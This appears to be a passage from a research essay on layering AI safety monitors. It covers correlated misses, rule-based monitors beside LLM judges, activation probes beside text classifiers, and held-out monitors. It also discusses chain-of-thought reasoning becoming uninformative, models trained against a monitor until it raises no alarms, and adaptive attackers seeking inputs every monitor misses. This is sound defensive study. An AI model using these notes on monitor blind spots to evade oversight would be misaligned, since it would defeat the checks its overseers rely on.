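If the monitors miss independently within each type, 1.84% of attacks get past both A and B, but only 0.64% get past both A and C. If the misses aren't independent, as many as 10% could get past both A and B, in which case B would add nothing, but at most 3% could get past both A and C. C is the least accurate monitor, but it is the best partner for A because it does well on the types of attack A tends to miss.

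Littlewood and Strigini use the term tailored diversity for choosing a second system that is strong where the first is weak. They distinguish it from separation, which means keeping the developers and equipment of two systems apart, and from forced diversity, which means making the systems use different methods. Only forced and tailored diversity could, in principle, make two systems miss the same attack less often than if they failed independently. Tailoring requires miss rates for each type of attack, and they complained that published tests often gave only averages.

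The main weakness of the rules in Yang's study also doesn't show in average miss rates. On two of the three collections, the rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions. On the third, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if their misses there were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through more than half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

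The count of equivalent layers can make such a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a judge misses 10% of actions, the rules miss 53%, and the rules catch nothing that the judge missed. The joint miss rate is still 10%, so the rules add no protection. But the count is about 1.57, because the rules' high miss rate raises the geometric mean of the two miss rates to 23%. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible count for each pair alongside the actual one. For the rules with a judge on the third collection, the lowest possible counts were 1.54 to 1.73 and the actual counts were 1.75 to 2.05, so the rules helped less than the actual counts alone suggest.

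Yang also tried the monitors on 558 risky scripts collected by another research team. The rules missed 77% of these and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from complete overlap to independence, pairs that included the rules came a little under halfway, while pairs of judges came 11% to 19% of the way. The rules were still more independent than the judges, but by a smaller margin than on the actions from their own project.

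### Separate evidence

Rules and judges apply different methods to the same text. Two monitors can also read different sources, which matters when the text itself is misleading. Zanolini found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) that monitors that read the same source can be misled together.

Giving each monitor its own evidence can hide problems that only appear when one monitor reads everything. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent for two nights in a hotel and the agent books twenty. The request and the booking each look ordinary, so a monitor has to compare them to detect the mistake.

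Anthropic had a similar experience with its safeguards against requests for help with weapons, an earlier version of which used one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read only the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a replacement, a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the replacement in 226,000, about half the rate. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the earlier rate testers would have found two or fewer in 226,000 attempts about one time in five. The replacement also used a larger model to check answers. Still, the result suggests that two monitors with half the evidence each may do no better than one with all of it.

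An organisation can avoid this problem by giving a second monitor evidence that is informative by itself. For example, a monitor can check whether a payment matches the company's records without using the AI agent's justification for the payment.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors to check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Even monitors with different developers, base models and methods depend on the same text, so they all lose their evidence at once if that text no longer reflects what the model is going to do. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for AI-text detectors also applies here, so no combination of monitors can find a difference that isn't in the text they read.

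Suppose three monitors read the reasoning, and each misses 10% of bad actions when the reasoning is informative and 90% when it isn't. Their misses are otherwise independent. An organisation could replace the third with a weaker monitor that reads only the actions and misses 30% of the bad ones in either case.

| Bad actions with informative reasoning | Missed by three monitors of reasoning | Missed by two monitors of reasoning and one of actions |
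|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 14.7% | 5.1% |

The third monitor of reasoning is the better choice only if the reasoning is almost always informative. When it is informative in 95% of cases, each of these monitors has an overall miss rate of 14%. Multiplying the three miss rates gives about a 0.3% chance that all three miss, which is less than a tenth of the true figure.

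Models' written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. The researchers concluded that as models become more capable, their reasoning will become harder to monitor, though they call both measures imperfect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

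The danger is greatest when a model's reasoning is the main clue to a problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases. Monitors of actions or internal activations may still work, but only if the actions or activations contain some sign of the problem. An action monitor may also miss an action that looks harmless until later steps reveal its purpose.

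### Probes beside text classifiers

Probes are a natural choice to pair with monitors that read text, because they read a model's internal activations and take very little compute to run. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compared pairs of monitors drawn from a probe and two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The researchers scored each pair with a weighted average of its two monitors' scores, and set every threshold so that the monitor or pair refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

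The probe and the larger text classifier together let through fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone, while pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All three monitors learned from the same kind of data, so a difference in method can apparently help even when the training data doesn't differ.

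The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which favours the pairs over the single monitors. This probably made little difference for the probe paired with the larger classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well. A bigger problem is that the probe was more accurate than the smaller text classifier, so some of the advantage of pairing with the probe may come from its accuracy rather than its different method. The correlation also compares scores rather than misses, so it doesn't show how often both monitors miss the same exchange.

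Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a gain from a similar combination in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. They combined a probe that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second monitor, a Gemini model prompted to classify the request. The probe's verdict stood when its score was very high or very low, and otherwise the second monitor decided. The researchers measured performance with a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a miss.

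The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consulting Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either monitor alone, and a cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

The two monitors may complement each other because each did better on a different group of harmful test prompts. On one group, the probe missed 3.0% and Flash 6.1%. On another, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash 13.5%. If the groups were equally common, Flash alone would miss 9.8%, while at most 8.3% would get past both monitors, by Littlewood and Strigini's upper limit. Having the probe also check every prompt would therefore catch at least some of what Flash missed, even if their misses overlapped as much as possible within each group.

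But neither company's system runs a second monitor on every input. In December 2025, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier and handled the rest alone. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a very low score, the classifier never checks it. A second monitor used this way can correct the first one's errors when the first is uncertain, but not when it is confident.

Adding a probe to another monitor doesn't always help much. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a classifier that used both a model's activations and the same model's written verdict. It was little more accurate than the better of the two alone. This may be because the model computes its verdict from those activations, so the verdict may contain little information that a probe can't already read. Anthropic's text classifiers, by contrast,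 were separate models.

Differences in method may also help monitors that all read text. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that examines reasoning one step at a time with two judges that assess it as a whole. At least one of the three erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only 2. For each pair, the overlap in errors (the number of problems both got wrong divided by the number either got wrong) was between 0.14 and 0.36. This low overlap doesn't mean that the errors were independent. Two independent checkers that each err on 5% of problems would have an overlap of only about 0.03, and would reach 0.14 only if each erred on about a quarter of the problems. The checkers clearly differ, but 15 problems are too few to measure the difference precisely.

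### Training data and held-out monitors

Two monitors that share a base model can still have different weaknesses if their training data differs, as the HateCheck tests of two hate-speech filters found. The rules in Yang's study similarly depended on their developers' experience. The developers tuned the rules on one collection of actions and added more after finding gaps with a second. On a third collection, which they had not written the rules for, the miss rate was more than eight times as high. A second monitor built by the same developers with the same examples in mind might well have the same gap.

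A monitor also adds less protection if developers have already used it to shape the system it watches. Suppose a company tests many versions of an AI model and discards every version that monitor A flags. Any bad versions that remain are ones A missed, so running A again won't find them. A held-out monitor can still find some, but fewer than its published miss rate suggests if its errors correlate with A's. In Yang's figures, for example, after one judge had screened out the dangerous actions it recognised, the other judge would have missed 49% of those left, compared with 10.5% of the original set. The rules would have missed 12%, slightly less than their usual rate.

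Training can have a stronger effect than selection, because it changes the model in response to the monitor. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that after researchers trained models directly against a monitor, that monitor no longer raised any alarms on a fixed set of test responses. This result covers only monitors used in training, so it doesn't show how well a held-out monitor would have worked.

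Evasion could also carry over to a held-out monitor that relies on the same evidence as the one used in training. The safest choice is therefore a monitor that developers have kept out of training and that uses different evidence. But if developers respond to its alarms by adjusting the model until the alarms stop, they have begun to tune the model on it, and the absence of alarms becomes less informative.

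### False alarms and adaptive attackers

Each extra monitor brings its own false alarms. Three of the judges in Yang's study wrongly flagged 4, 16 and 18 of the 379 harmless actions. If a single flag blocks an action, the three together would block between 18 and 38 harmless actions (4.7% to 10%), depending on how many they flagged in common. A judge's false alarm count can also change unexpectedly between runs. Yang's records list 6 false alarms for an earlier run of one judge and 76 for a later run that presented the actions differently, though both supposedly used the same model version.

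An organisation could also catch more bad inputs by lowering the first monitor's threshold, so a second monitor is worth adding only if the pair catches more than that for the same number of false alarms. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of bad inputs at a false-positive rate of 1% and 7% at a rate of 2%. If the second monitor also has a false-positive rate of 1%, the pair's rate is at most 2%, so the pair does better than the lower threshold if it misses less than 7% of bad inputs.

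| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches | Pair's miss rate | Better choice at a false-positive rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Add the second monitor |
| 30% | 7% | No difference |
| 20% | 8% | Lower the first monitor's threshold |

A second monitor adds protection if the pair performs better than either monitor alone at the same refusal rate. A monitor that is weak or too similar to the first can fail this test even though it catches some extra inputs. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier passed it.

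Yang also raises the more serious objection that an adaptive attacker can look for inputs that both monitors miss. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Reducing shared misses can still make it harder to find inputs that every monitor misses. If an attacker submitted dangerous actions from Yang's collection at random, either judge alone would miss about one in 9 or 10. Both judges would miss about one in 19, and the rules and a judge would both miss one in 80. Each failed attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker. But these figures overstate the protection against an attacker who knows what the monitors rely on, because that attacker doesn't have to choose at random.

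Tests with people who keep changing their approach are more informative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes tests in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on a system that combines a probe with a text classifier. They found one serious weakness. An earlier system, which used two text classifiers in sequence, had five in 569,000 attempts. The newer system's rate is lower, but even if it were no better than the earlier one, testers would have found one weakness or none about half the time. The saving in computation is much clearer, as the newer system used about an eighth as much. It refused slightly more production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.
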